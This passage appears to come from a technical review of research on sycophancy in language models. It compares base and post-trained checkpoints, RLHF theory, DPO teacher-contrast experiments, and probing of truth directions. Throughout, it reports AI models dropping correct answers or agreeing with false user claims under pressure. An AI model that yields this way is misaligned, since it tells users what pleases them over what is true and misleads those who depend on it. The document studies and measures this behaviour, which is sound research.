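To isolate the effect of instruction tuning, the researchers compared 23 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, matched by family and size. The median lead rose by 10.75 logits. The push rose by 2.67 logits, but most of that increase reflects the larger scale of the tuned models' logits. Measured in standard deviations of each model's own leads, the lead still rose by 1.10, while the change in push was indistinguishable from zero. The flip rate on the same questions fell from 23.3% to 16.3%.

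De Marez and colleagues found that instruction tuning helped in 17 of the 23 pairs under each model's most damaging kind of pressure. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. In the smallest models, instruction tuning seemed to make the push larger even relative to the spread of leads.

Averages can also hide changes near the point where answers flip. When the user offered a bribe for the false answer, the typical tuned model ended up with a much larger lead for the true answer than its base model. Yet the flip rate hardly changed, because the tuned models kept 327 answers that their base models had given up, but gave up 301 that their base models had kept. Only answers near the boundary can flip, so adding ten logits to the lead of an answer that was already safe doesn't change the flip rate.

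This study compares base models with finished ones, so it can't show whether SFT or preference training enlarged the leads. De Marez and colleagues warn that training a model to be less overconfident might shrink its leads and so make it yield more. Confidence and yielding could therefore change together even if the push to yield came from a wholly separate pathway.

### The dispute over which stage introduces yielding

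Yang and colleagues argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that preference training plays a secondary role in sycophancy. They measured three kinds: giving up correct answers to mathematical and medical questions, agreeing with the user's opinions, and protecting the user's self-image when giving advice. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses at each training stage.

| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Released |
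|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers dropped | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
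| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was an increase of only 0.3 points. Of these scores, the rate of dropped answers comes closest to measuring yielding. Preference training reduced that rate in two models and raised it slightly in the third.

This test's stronger rebuttals may explain why its high base scores seem to contradict the finding that base models hold firm under a bare objection. The rebuttals escalated from simple disagreement to claims of authority, then to a justification, and finally to a citation, so some of the pressure looked like evidence. The base models also had to write free-form answers for another language model to judge, and they often produced malformed text, which the researchers tried to filter out.

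Even the apparent drop from base model to SFT depends on which checkpoints one compares. SmolLM3 has an extra stage, mid-training, that continues pretraining on a smaller, more selective mix of data. Its rate of dropped answers fell to 24.5% after that stage, and SFT then more than doubled it to 53.4%, although the table alone suggests that SFT made the model more resistant.

Yang and colleagues also examined the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates agreement with a user's opinion from disagreement, then measured how strongly training examples activated it. SFT examples scored about as high on average as preference examples, and there were 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. They conclude that SFT gives a model more exposure to sycophancy than preference training does.

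However, DPO learns from the difference between preferred and rejected responses, not from the average content of its examples, and the preferred responses scored higher in all three model families. A small dataset with a consistent difference could have more effect than a large one that merely contains agreeable text. The direction also came from opinion questions, so it may have little bearing on whether models drop correct answers. Many of the SFT responses came from other companies' models that had already been through preference training, so SFT could have passed on a habit that preference training created in those models, as the researchers acknowledge.

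*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* traces yielding further back in training, using 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages. It measures how much more often a model drops a given verdict after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. In most lineages, this effect was present before post-training. Across 29 of the 30 lineages, the typical difference in the effect between the base and released models was 0.11, with increases in some lineages and decreases in others.

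The increase often coincided with a change in training. In OLMo-3 7B, the effect rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of the start of mid-training, when the developers introduced data containing instructions. In Apertus v1 8B, it stayed low until SFT. A behaviour found in a base model therefore may not have come from predicting ordinary text, because some base models have already trained on material that resembles SFT data. The developers changed several things at each of these points, so the timing alone doesn't prove that instruction data caused the increase.

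This evidence is harder to reconcile with the 13-checkpoint study, but the two measure different things. Here the supplied verdicts were usually moral, and a change counted whether the verdict was right or wrong. The effect also depended on the kind of pressure. After the same 2,000 steps of mid-training, bare challenges such as "Are you sure?" still moved OLMo-3 no more than the neutral remark did, and their effect was only 0.17 at step 4,000.

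The neutral remark may also help explain Llama-3.1's oddly flat line. On factual claims, an opposing opinion made the base version of Llama-3.1-8B change its verdict only 6 percentage points more often than the neutral remark did, compared with 22 points for the released version. If the same is true of multiple-choice answers, many of the base model's flips may come from general instability and have little to do with what the user said.

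*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* gives another reason not to judge a training stage by its average yielding rate. After controlling for how models respond without pressure, the paper found that base models' behavior was a weak predictor of which questions their released versions would yield on. Two models built from the same Llama-3.1 base differed sharply on a story about a person who gives peanut cookies to a friend with a nut allergy. An opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3, but from 49% to 60% in Meta's Instruct model. A training stage could thus change which questions a model yields on while leaving its overall rate almost unchanged.

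DPO's contribution to this rearrangement varies by training route. In OLMo-3 7B's Instruct route, the score for how well a checkpoint predicts the released model's pattern rose from 0.53 after SFT to 0.92 after DPO, where 1 is a perfect prediction. In the Think route, which trains the model to reason before it answers, the score rose only from 0.89 to 0.91. Later checkpoints usually resemble the released model more because less training separates them, so the increase between stages is better evidence of DPO's contribution than the high score after DPO.

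The wording of the pressure probably explains some of the remaining conflict. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that yielding more than doubled at the DPO stage of OLMo 3 7B Instruct, while Yang and colleagues found an increase of about 3 points at the same stage. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), which follows the first paper's setup, gives "That's incorrect. Acknowledge the mistake." as an example of the challenge. This is an order to concede, so it may test obedience as well as deference on the facts.

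*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven closed models and found that the kind of pressure affected which models yielded most. It compared users who stated the opposite verdict with users who only challenged the model's verdict. Model rankings agreed closely within each kind of pressure, with average correlations above 0.8, but the average correlation between the two kinds was −0.01. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often after a stated opinion and 5 points more often after a mild challenge. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more sensitive to the challenge.

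Results also depend on which outcome researchers count. A model abandons its answer when it switches to any other option or refuses to choose, but it flips only when it switches to the user's answer. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) warns that confusing the two can reverse the sign of a main comparison.

The training stage at which yielding arises seems to depend on the kind of pressure and on the model. Models are already sensitive to a claim in the prompt before post-training. There is less evidence on objections made after the model has answered, and it is mixed. Tülu-3 gave way to a bare objection more often after SFT and then less often after DPO, whereas OLMo 3 7B Instruct yielded to a blunter challenge more than twice as often after DPO as before it. These results are compatible with Gupta and colleagues' view that alignment tuning largely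 creates the susceptibility, since their study includes SFT in alignment tuning and counts flips without separating the push from the lead.

### Uncertainty predicts yielding

Models tend to yield more on questions they are unsure about. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven post-trained models on ten-option multiple-choice questions. The researchers sampled each model's answer up to 100 times and used the entropy of those answers to measure uncertainty. After the model answered a four-option version, they offered a new wrong option and asked whether it would switch. The table shows how often the models switched, on average.

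| Questions | All samples agreed | Samples differed |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Results varied widely around the averages. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7% of the time when its samples agreed and 77% when they differed. Olmo 3.1 32B showed almost no relationship between sample agreement and switching on business questions, but it rarely switched at all.

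Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to alignment training. They attribute the rest to uncertainty, reasoning that yielding caused only by alignment wouldn't depend on how uncertain the model was. But if preference training added a pathway that supplied a constant push, yielding would still depend strongly on uncertainty, even though the pathway didn't use the model's confidence as an input. In the earlier example, a constant push of 3 flipped only the two least certain answers.

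Measured entropy can also be zero when the model is not completely certain. If a model gives its answer a probability of 99%, 100 samples will all be identical more than a third of the time. If the remaining probability belongs to one other option, the answer leads it by 4.6 logits. At a probability of 99.9999%, the lead would be about 14. Both questions could be classed as "certain", but a push of 8 logits toward the other option would flip only the first answer.

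The closed models also yield more when they are uncertain, but they still yield on questions that seem settled. Huang and Zhang sampled each model's verdict 21 times on each of 240 moral stories. The effect of pressure was about 40 percentage points larger on stories where the samples were clearly divided than on stories where all 21 agreed. But all 21 agreed on most stories, so those stories still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models most swayed by stated opinions.

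### Yielding at high confidence

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, describe yielding as a competition between two signals. The social signal is how much pressure raises the logit of the false answer, and the information signal is the model's lead before any pressure:

$$S = L(\text{false} \mid \text{pressure}) - L(\text{false} \mid \text{neutral}), \qquad I = L(\text{true} \mid \text{neutral}) - L(\text{false} \mid \text{neutral})$$

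Here $L$ is the logit of an answer. In three models, a straight line on a plot of $S$ against $I$ separated yielding from resistance with 73 to 90% accuracy. The researchers take this as strong support for their mechanism.

Much of that success follows from the definitions. If pressure leaves the true answer's logit unchanged, $S$ is how much pressure raises the false answer's logit and $I$ is the true answer's initial lead, so the false answer overtakes the true one exactly when $S$ is larger than $I$. The plot shows that the logits predict the answer. It doesn't show how the network computed those logits, because a separate pathway, a changed confidence representation and a rerouted signal would all produce the same line.

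The relationship between yielding and confidence is more informative because it differed so much between models. Zhang and Chen measured confidence as the probability of the true answer minus that of the false one. Under strong group pressure, the fitted yielding rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed above 60% even as this difference approached 1, whereas yielding by InternLM3-8B fell almost to zero once the difference passed 0.6.

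But this measure has the same weakness as sampled entropy. With only two candidate answers, leads of 5 and 12 logits give probability differences of 0.987 and 0.99999, which look the same on a graph. Qwen2.5 may have yielded on answers with smaller leads and kept those with larger ones. In the 13-checkpoint study, the same model kept most of its firmest answers under pressure from a single user, although the different kind of pressure could also explain that.

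### How much yielding could ignore confidence

These results do put a limit on one kind of mechanism. Suppose that on a share $q$ of questions, something makes the model yield whatever its lead, and that on the rest the outcome depends on the lead. Then

$$\text{yielding rate at lead } \ell = q + (1-q)\,f(\ell)$$

where $f(\ell)$ is the rate of ordinary, lead-dependent yielding. Since $f$ can't be negative, $q$ can't exceed the yielding rate on the model's firmest answers, as long as the override is equally likely at every lead.

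This caps $q$ at between 6% and 52% for bare objections in the released models that Yao and colleagues tested. When the user names a wrong answer, the cap is about 25% for Qwen2.5 Instruct and 100%, meaning no limit, for OLMo-2. The caps apply only to a mechanism that overrides the lead. They do not limit a pathway that adds a constant push regardless of the model's confidence, because that push would not change the firmest answers if their leads were large enough.

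None of the studies gives a lower limit above zero for post-trained models. A large enough constant push could explain every flip, including those in OLMo-2. To rule that out, researchers would need to measure the push after the user objects, over a wide range of leads. Repeating the measurement in the SFT and DPO checkpoints of one lineage would show whether preference training changed the size of the push or how it depends on the lead.

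## Preference-training experiments with controlled data

Developers usually change both the data and the objective between training stages, so comparing released checkpoints can't show which change affected yielding. Researchers can separate the two effects by training copies of one checkpoint on different preference data, or on the same data with different objectives.

Before looking at the experiments, it helps to have a formal result on when a reward for agreement would increase yielding.

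### When optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues prove their result for the ideal solution to the RLHF objective. The ideal model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a weight that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The weight is $w(y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is again the penalty on drift.

Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. The average of $g$ is then the rate of agreement. Under the trained model, this average is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,w] / \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]$, where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}$ is an average over the reference model's responses. Subtracting the original rate gives

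$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,w] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}$$

The denominator is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when agreeing responses tend to have higher weights. If the reference model agrees with probability $p$, and the average weights of agreeing and correcting responses are $m_1$ and $m_0$, the change becomes

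$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}$$

Suppose the SFT model concedes that Sydney is the capital 20% of the time, every concession scores 1 point more than every defence of Canberra, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds of conceding then rise by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, which raises the rate of conceding to 65%.

Shapira and colleagues note that $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the reference model is confident, which nearly eliminates the effect. In the example, a model that conceded 0.1% of the time would concede only 0.7% of the time after training. But a large enough reward can make even a confident model concede. If concessions scored 5 points more, the same model would go from 0.1% to 96%. A given reward gap adds the same amount to the log-odds of conceding wherever the model starts, so the change in how often it concedes can depend on its confidence even when the reward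 doesn't refer to confidence.

The average reward doesn't always determine whether training increases or reduces agreement, because the weights are exponential in the reward. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 10% score 4. Agreement has the lower average reward, at 0.4. Training reduces agreement when $\beta$ is 10 but increases it when $\beta$ is 1, because the smaller $\beta$ gives the few high-scoring responses much more weight.

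Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the people who label the data. If the Bradley-Terry model fits their choices, the average reward gap equals the labellers' log-odds of preferring agreement, averaged over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response. This gap can be negative even when labellers usually prefer agreement. For example, if they prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative.

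They also propose a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false claim:

$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

The penalty is just large enough to make the two average weights equal. In the first example it is 1 point, which keeps the rate of conceding at 20%. Of all the policies that don't increase agreement on a prompt, the resulting policy is the closest to the ordinary RLHF policy in KL divergence. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the paper also derives a version with one penalty for all false claims.

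Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement with false claims, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. It also does not remove any tendency to yield that the model learned before preference training.

The theorem treats each prompt separately and assumes that the model can adopt any distribution of responses. It therefore doesn't cover what a network learns on one kind of prompt and carries over to another.

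### How much agreement real preference data reward

Human preference data slightly favour agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public datasets. HH-RLHF contains choices by crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of a site that compares models, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. A language model graded how far each response endorsed the user's claim, on a seven-step scale. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable response.

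| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Some of this agreement is appropriate, because users are often right. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 4 points in Community Alignment. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, 3 points in HH-RLHF and −2 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model to associate agreement with reward more broadly, even if the agreement in the dataset is justified.

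They didn't train models on these choices, so the suggestion is untested. Instead, they trained Llama 3.2 3B with rewards from an AI judge. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses. For each value, they trained one model with a judge that emphasised it and another with a judge that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of responses and the second in 36.9%, compared with 37.9% under a neutral judge. For all 20 values, the model in the first group agreed inappropriately more often than its counterpart, but with 20 randomly chosen values the differences went in both directions.

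These results fit the theorem, but the effect is small, and the test measured inappropriate agreement in a single response. It did not measure whether the models gave up correct answers.

### Yielding learned from data without examples of it

Data that seemed, if anything, to reward correcting the user had a much larger effect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* examines the DPO stage of OLMo 3 7B. The researchers asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then replied with 11 challenges that named no other answer, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." On average, the model yielded 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

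The DPO dataset has about 260,000 pairs, only 4% of which have more than one turn. A search for users correcting the model on a fact found 11 cases, and the model didn't give up a correct answer in any of them. The researchers also had a language model judge whether each response endorsed the user's stance. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false claim, it was preferred only 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% for true claims.

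This seems to result from which models wrote the responses. For nearly half of the pairs, OLMo's developers used Qwen3-32B to write every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B to write every rejected one, assuming that the larger model's answers would be better. These two models are the teachers, and the model that trains on their responses is the student. On the same test, Qwen3-32B yielded 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B yielded 0.6% of the time.

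DPO can pick up such a difference because the best way to guess which response came from the chosen teacher is to ask how much more probable each response is under that teacher than under the other. The loss therefore pushes the student towards

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \approx \log \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)} + \text{constant}$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the chosen and rejected teachers' probabilities, and the constant depends only on the prompt. The student learns the contrast between the teachers, so it can end up yielding more than either of them. This formula applies to the training prompts, though, and almost none of those contained a challenge. The student must have generalised from other differences between the teachers' responses.

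The researchers tested the idea by training 15 students from the same SFT checkpoint with different pairs of teachers. They predicted how often each student would yield from the log ratio of its teachers' yielding rates, $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, which is $\ln(13.6/0.6) \approx 3.1$ for the original pair. The log ratio explained 76% of the variation among students ($R^2$).

With Qwen3-32B as the chosen teacher, the student yielded 35% of the time according to the main text, or 38.1% in the detailed results. Reversing the labels, so that the other teacher was chosen, lowered the rate to 0.6%. The prompts, responses and objective were the same, so the direction of the preference must have caused the difference.

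It is less certain that the teachers' yielding rates are what matters. Larger teachers are usually more capable as well as more prone to yielding. The student with reversed labels also became less accurate, falling from 56% to 39% on the full set, partly because long answers were cut off before they named an option. In the detailed results, the smaller model yields more in two pairs of teachers, which helps to separate size from yielding.

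| Chosen teacher (its yielding) | Rejected teacher (its yielding) | Student's yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

The OLMo-2 teachers support the researchers' explanation, because the student yielded more when the chosen teacher was the smaller model, which yields more. The last two rows count against it. Qwen3-14B yields slightly less than Qwen3-4B, yet using it as the chosen teacher doubled the student's yielding from the starting 12%. Another difference between larger and smaller Qwen models, perhaps in style or ability, probably contributes too.

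Yielding depends on the training objective as well as the data. Six other methods that learn from good and bad responses (KTO, two versions of APO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO) raised yielding to between 32% and 45%. The highest figure is unreliable because that model often failed to give a readable answer. SFT on the chosen responses alone raised yielding to only 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Imitating Qwen3-32B had some effect, but learning to prefer its responses over Qwen3-0.6B's had a much larger one.

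The same approach helps with the dispute over training stages, in which Yang and colleagues found that preference training reduced yielding in Tülu 3. DPO on Tülu 3's own data also reduced yielding to the 11 challenges in this study, from 11% to 7%. When the researchers kept Tülu's prompts but replaced the responses with ones from the two original Qwen teachers, DPO raised the rate to 27%. Whether preference training increases yielding can therefore depend on the source of the responses.

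### Different challenges, different effects

The results change when the user names a wrong answer. Averaged over six such challenges, the OLMo SFT checkpoint already yielded 97.5% of the time and the DPO checkpoint 96.7%. Even the student with reversed labels, which almost never gave in to a bare challenge, yielded to a named alternative 81.7% of the time. With the SFT and DPO rates so close to 100%, DPO could have made the push much larger or smaller without changing many answers.

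Tülu 3 gives a clearer comparison because it started lower. Training on the Qwen responses more than doubled yielding to bare challenges, but reduced yielding to named alternatives from 71% to 60%. If DPO had added one pathway that responded to any disagreement, both rates should have risen. DPO could still have added a pathway specific to bare challenges. It could also have changed how firmly the model holds its answer, if naming an alternative also triggers a separate tendency to copy the user's option.

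### What a diffuse signal implies about a pathway

The researchers tried to find the training pairs responsible for OLMo's increase. They calculated the average difference between the SFT and DPO checkpoints' activations on the test questions, and did the same for the chosen and rejected responses in each training pair. They then removed the pairs whose difference was closest in direction to the difference between the checkpoints. Yielding didn't fall even after they removed 60,000 pairs. Another method, which selected the 25,000 pairs most likely to encourage yielding, worked barely better than choosing pairs at random.

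Training on random subsets gave similar results. Yielding reached 14% with 10,000 of the pairs written by the two Qwen teachers, 27% with 50,000, and 31% with 75,000, which is about the level of the full DPO checkpoint. This makes the filtering result less surprising, because if 75,000 pairs are enough, removing 60,000 from 260,000 would leave plenty, even if the removed pairs carried somewhat more of the signal than average.

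A signal spread over so many examples can still create a localised pathway in the network. Each example contributes a small update to the weights, and if those updates share a component, they can add up to one concentrated change.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model that it loved cats, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those numbers. The student came to prefer cats, although no example mentioned them. Training had shifted the student's activations along one direction, close to the direction of the shift that the instruction caused in the teacher. Adding that direction to the original model's activations made it favour cats much more often. Resetting the student's activations along that direction removed more than half of the effect.

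Such a change can also be localised by layer. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) steered a teacher model at a chosen range of layers while the model generated training data for a student. When that range was moved later, the layer at which the student's activations best matched the steering also moved later.

But neither experiment shows that OLMo learned to yield in this way. In Blank and colleagues' experiment, the student models learned by SFT from a teacher that was the same model, whereas OLMo's main teachers were from a different model family. The students picked up the preference when trained with LoRA, but not when training updated all the weights, as OLMo's DPO stage does. The experiments with toxic text are a counterexample in the other direction, because DPO changed the network diffusely even though every pair contained an obvious contrast.

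The OLMo researchers found that their average difference in activations had its strongest causal effect on yielding at layer 20. This suggests that some of the change may be easy to manipulate at a single layer. However, a vector at one layer reflects the combined effect of all earlier layers, so it doesn't identify the components that produced the change. The vector could carry lower confidence, a signal to comply, or both.

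The students trained on original and reversed labels are well suited to testing this because they share a starting checkpoint, prompts, responses and objective, but one often yields when challenged and the other almost never does. A researcher could measure internal confidence in both students before and after a challenge, using questions that both answer correctly. The shared-change account predicts that confidence will fall more in the student that often yields.

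### Training deference to depend on confidence

Preference training can also make a model defer more sensibly. In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to weigh the strength of its own evidence against the reliability of a source. Each problem had two possible answers and several clues with stated reliabilities. Together, the clues gave one answer a probability $p$. A source then asserted the other answer and stated its probability $r$ of being right.

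Bayes' theorem implies that the model should switch only if the source's reliability $r$ is greater than the first answer's probability $p$. The clues favour the first answer by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ in log-odds, and the source favours the other by $\log\frac{r}{1-r}$. A source that is right 75% of the time should therefore change an answer with a probability of 70%, but not one with a probability of 80%.

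Yang and Yeung first showed that a simpler kind of training fails to teach the model to tell reliable sources from useless ones. They rewarded the model for resisting bare pressure and for accepting testimony, regardless of the source's reliability. As they gave more weight to accepting testimony, the model went from following reliable sources 0% of the time to 97%, but its rejection rate for sources no better than chance fell from 85% to 0%. The untrained model told the two apart better, accepting 67% of the reliable sources and rejecting 52% of the useless ones.

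They then used DPO on examples covering many combinations of $p$ and $r$, where the preferred response always followed the correct rule. Across three runs, the model decided correctly 84% of the time on average, up from 64% before training. The reliability at which the model switched rose with the strength of its evidence, from about 0.75 when $p$ was 0.6 to about 0.89 when $p$ was 0.9. This rise is roughly half what the rule requires, and the model was too reluctant to switch when its evidence was weak.

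IPO worked as well as DPO, but SFT on the same preferred responses reached only 50% and produced no threshold. As in the OLMo experiments, training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses had an effect that training on the preferred responses alone did not. The DPO model also handled percentages, although its training had used only decimals. It failed with phrases such as "3 of 4 comparable cases", and it usually followed a source's own account of its reliability over an independent audit.

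Deference after preference training can therefore depend on the strength of the model's evidence, so the training doesn't always produce an override that ignores confidence. But Yang and Yeung didn't measure activations, and they calculated $p$ from the clues in the prompt instead of measuring the model's internal confidence.

The rising threshold also doesn't show that the mechanism behind deference uses the model's confidence. An added component that used only the source's stated reliability and pushed the answer by $\log\frac{r}{1-r}$ would produce the same threshold, and rerouting could too. To distinguish the two, a researcher could steer the model's internal confidence while keeping the clues and the source unchanged, then check whether the push changes.

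## Directions for truth and for yielding, before and after post-training

If post-training changed how a model represents truth, the direction that separates true statements from false ones should differ between a base model and the chat model built on it. Researchers have made this comparison for plain facts, for answers a model gives to agree with a user, and for the difference between yielding and resisting. They mostly compared base models with fully post-trained ones, so the changes they found could come from SFT as easily as from preference training.

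### Plain facts keep their direction

Du and colleagues gave short true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", to three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, Meta's Instruct model, and an SFT model that other developers had trained from the same base. For each model, they averaged the activations at the end of the true statements and subtracted the average for the false ones. The resulting truth directions were very similar in all three models.

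The base model's direction also worked in the other two models. A probe built from the base model's activations on five sets of statements could classify the Instruct model's activations on a sixth set. Its accuracy was always within 4 percentage points of that of a probe built from the Instruct model's activations, and it was higher on three of the six sets.

The researchers then steered the models along the direction to change their verdicts. For false statements, they scored the result as a share of the largest possible shift:

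$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}}}{1 - D_{\text{before}}}, \qquad D = P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$$

If steering raises $D$ from −0.6 to 0.8, the effect is 1.4 divided by 1.6, or about 0.88. On statements about cities, the Instruct model's own direction had an effect of 0.88, and the base model's had an effect of 0.90. The two effects differed by at most 0.04 on each of the six sets.

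This is good evidence against a version of the shared-change account in which post-training scrambles the representation of truth in general. But comparing directions doesn't measure the strength of the truth signal. If training halved the distance between true and false statements along the same line, the two directions would still match perfectly. The experiment also didn't include a user who disagreed with the model, so it can't show what happens to the truth signal under pressure.

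Refusal is a useful comparison because it shows that the method can detect a changed direction. Du and colleagues calculated a refusal direction in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests. They removed it from the Instruct model's activations to stop refusals of harmful requests, and added it to cause refusals of harmless ones.

| Direction used in the Instruct model | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
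|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model's own | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model's | 36% | 98% |
| Base model's | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect. But the base model refused only 21% of harmful requests to begin with, so its direction may mostly reflect how harmful a request is rather than a decision to refuse. Researchers face the same difficulty when they look for yielding in a base model that rarely yields.

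### Why patching worked in only one direction

When Du and colleagues patched activations between models, activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained models, but patching in the other direction often failed.

The failure did not come from facts moving to a different part of the network. When the researchers patched activations within each model, the same places mattered before and after post-training: the subject of the statement, its object and the last token. In the Llama models, maps of these effects had correlations of at least 0.98 between the base and Instruct versions. (The researchers scaled each map to its own range and set the lower half to zero, so the maps would also miss a uniform change in strength.)

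An activation patch replaces everything the model has stored at a position, and truth is only a small part of it, which may be why truth directions transfer when activations do not. The post-trained activation might contain the same truth signal together with other information that the base model's later layers handle badly. The tests also transferred the truth direction only from the base model to the post-trained ones, and patching worked that way too.

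In entity tracking, by contrast, Llama-7B could immediately use activations from its fine-tuned version, so transferring activations from a fine-tuned model to its base model does not always fail. One could investigate the failure by transferring only the part of the post-trained activation that lies along the truth direction. If the base model then changed its verdict, we would know that the truth signal was still compatible with the base model and that something else in the activation had caused the failure.

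### Answers that agree with the user move away from ordinary truth

Ying and colleagues compared the false answers that base and chat models give to agree with a user. They first asked each science question alone to find the model's own answer. Then they repeated the question with a short biography of a user who had a doctorate and stated an answer.

In the sycophantic examples, the user named a different option and the model switched to it. In the honest examples, the same user named the option the model had already chosen, and the model gave that answer again. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't separate the two just by detecting agreement. It has to detect whether the answer differs from the one the model gave without the user's suggestion.

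The researchers trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and tested them on these examples. In the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, the probes had an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.59 for the 8B model and 0.62 for the 70B model. If the probe's readings are normally distributed with equal spread, we can convert these scores into distances:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

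Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $s$ is the gap between the average readings for honest and sycophantic answers, measured in standard deviations. The gap is about 0.9 in the base models, 0.4 in the 70B chat model and 0.3 in the 8B chat model. Post-training therefore seems to remove more than half of the gap along the ordinary truth direction.

This result is compatible with the one for plain facts because the two studies compared different directions. For example, the ordinary truth direction could point east both before and after post-training, while the difference between honest and sycophantic answers points northeast in the base model and almost due north in the chat model. Du and colleagues compared the truth direction before and after post-training and found no change. Ying and colleagues compared the truth direction with the honest-sycophantic difference and found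 that the two were further apart after post-training.

To measure the angle between two probe directions, $w_A$ and $w_B$, Ying and colleagues used a modified cosine:

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, so the modified cosine gives more weight to dimensions along which the activations vary a lot. An ordinary cosine weights every dimension equally, including thousands that hardly vary and mostly add noise. The modified cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one kind of truth worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. By this measure too, sycophantic answers were closer to ordinary truth in the base Llama models than in the chat models.

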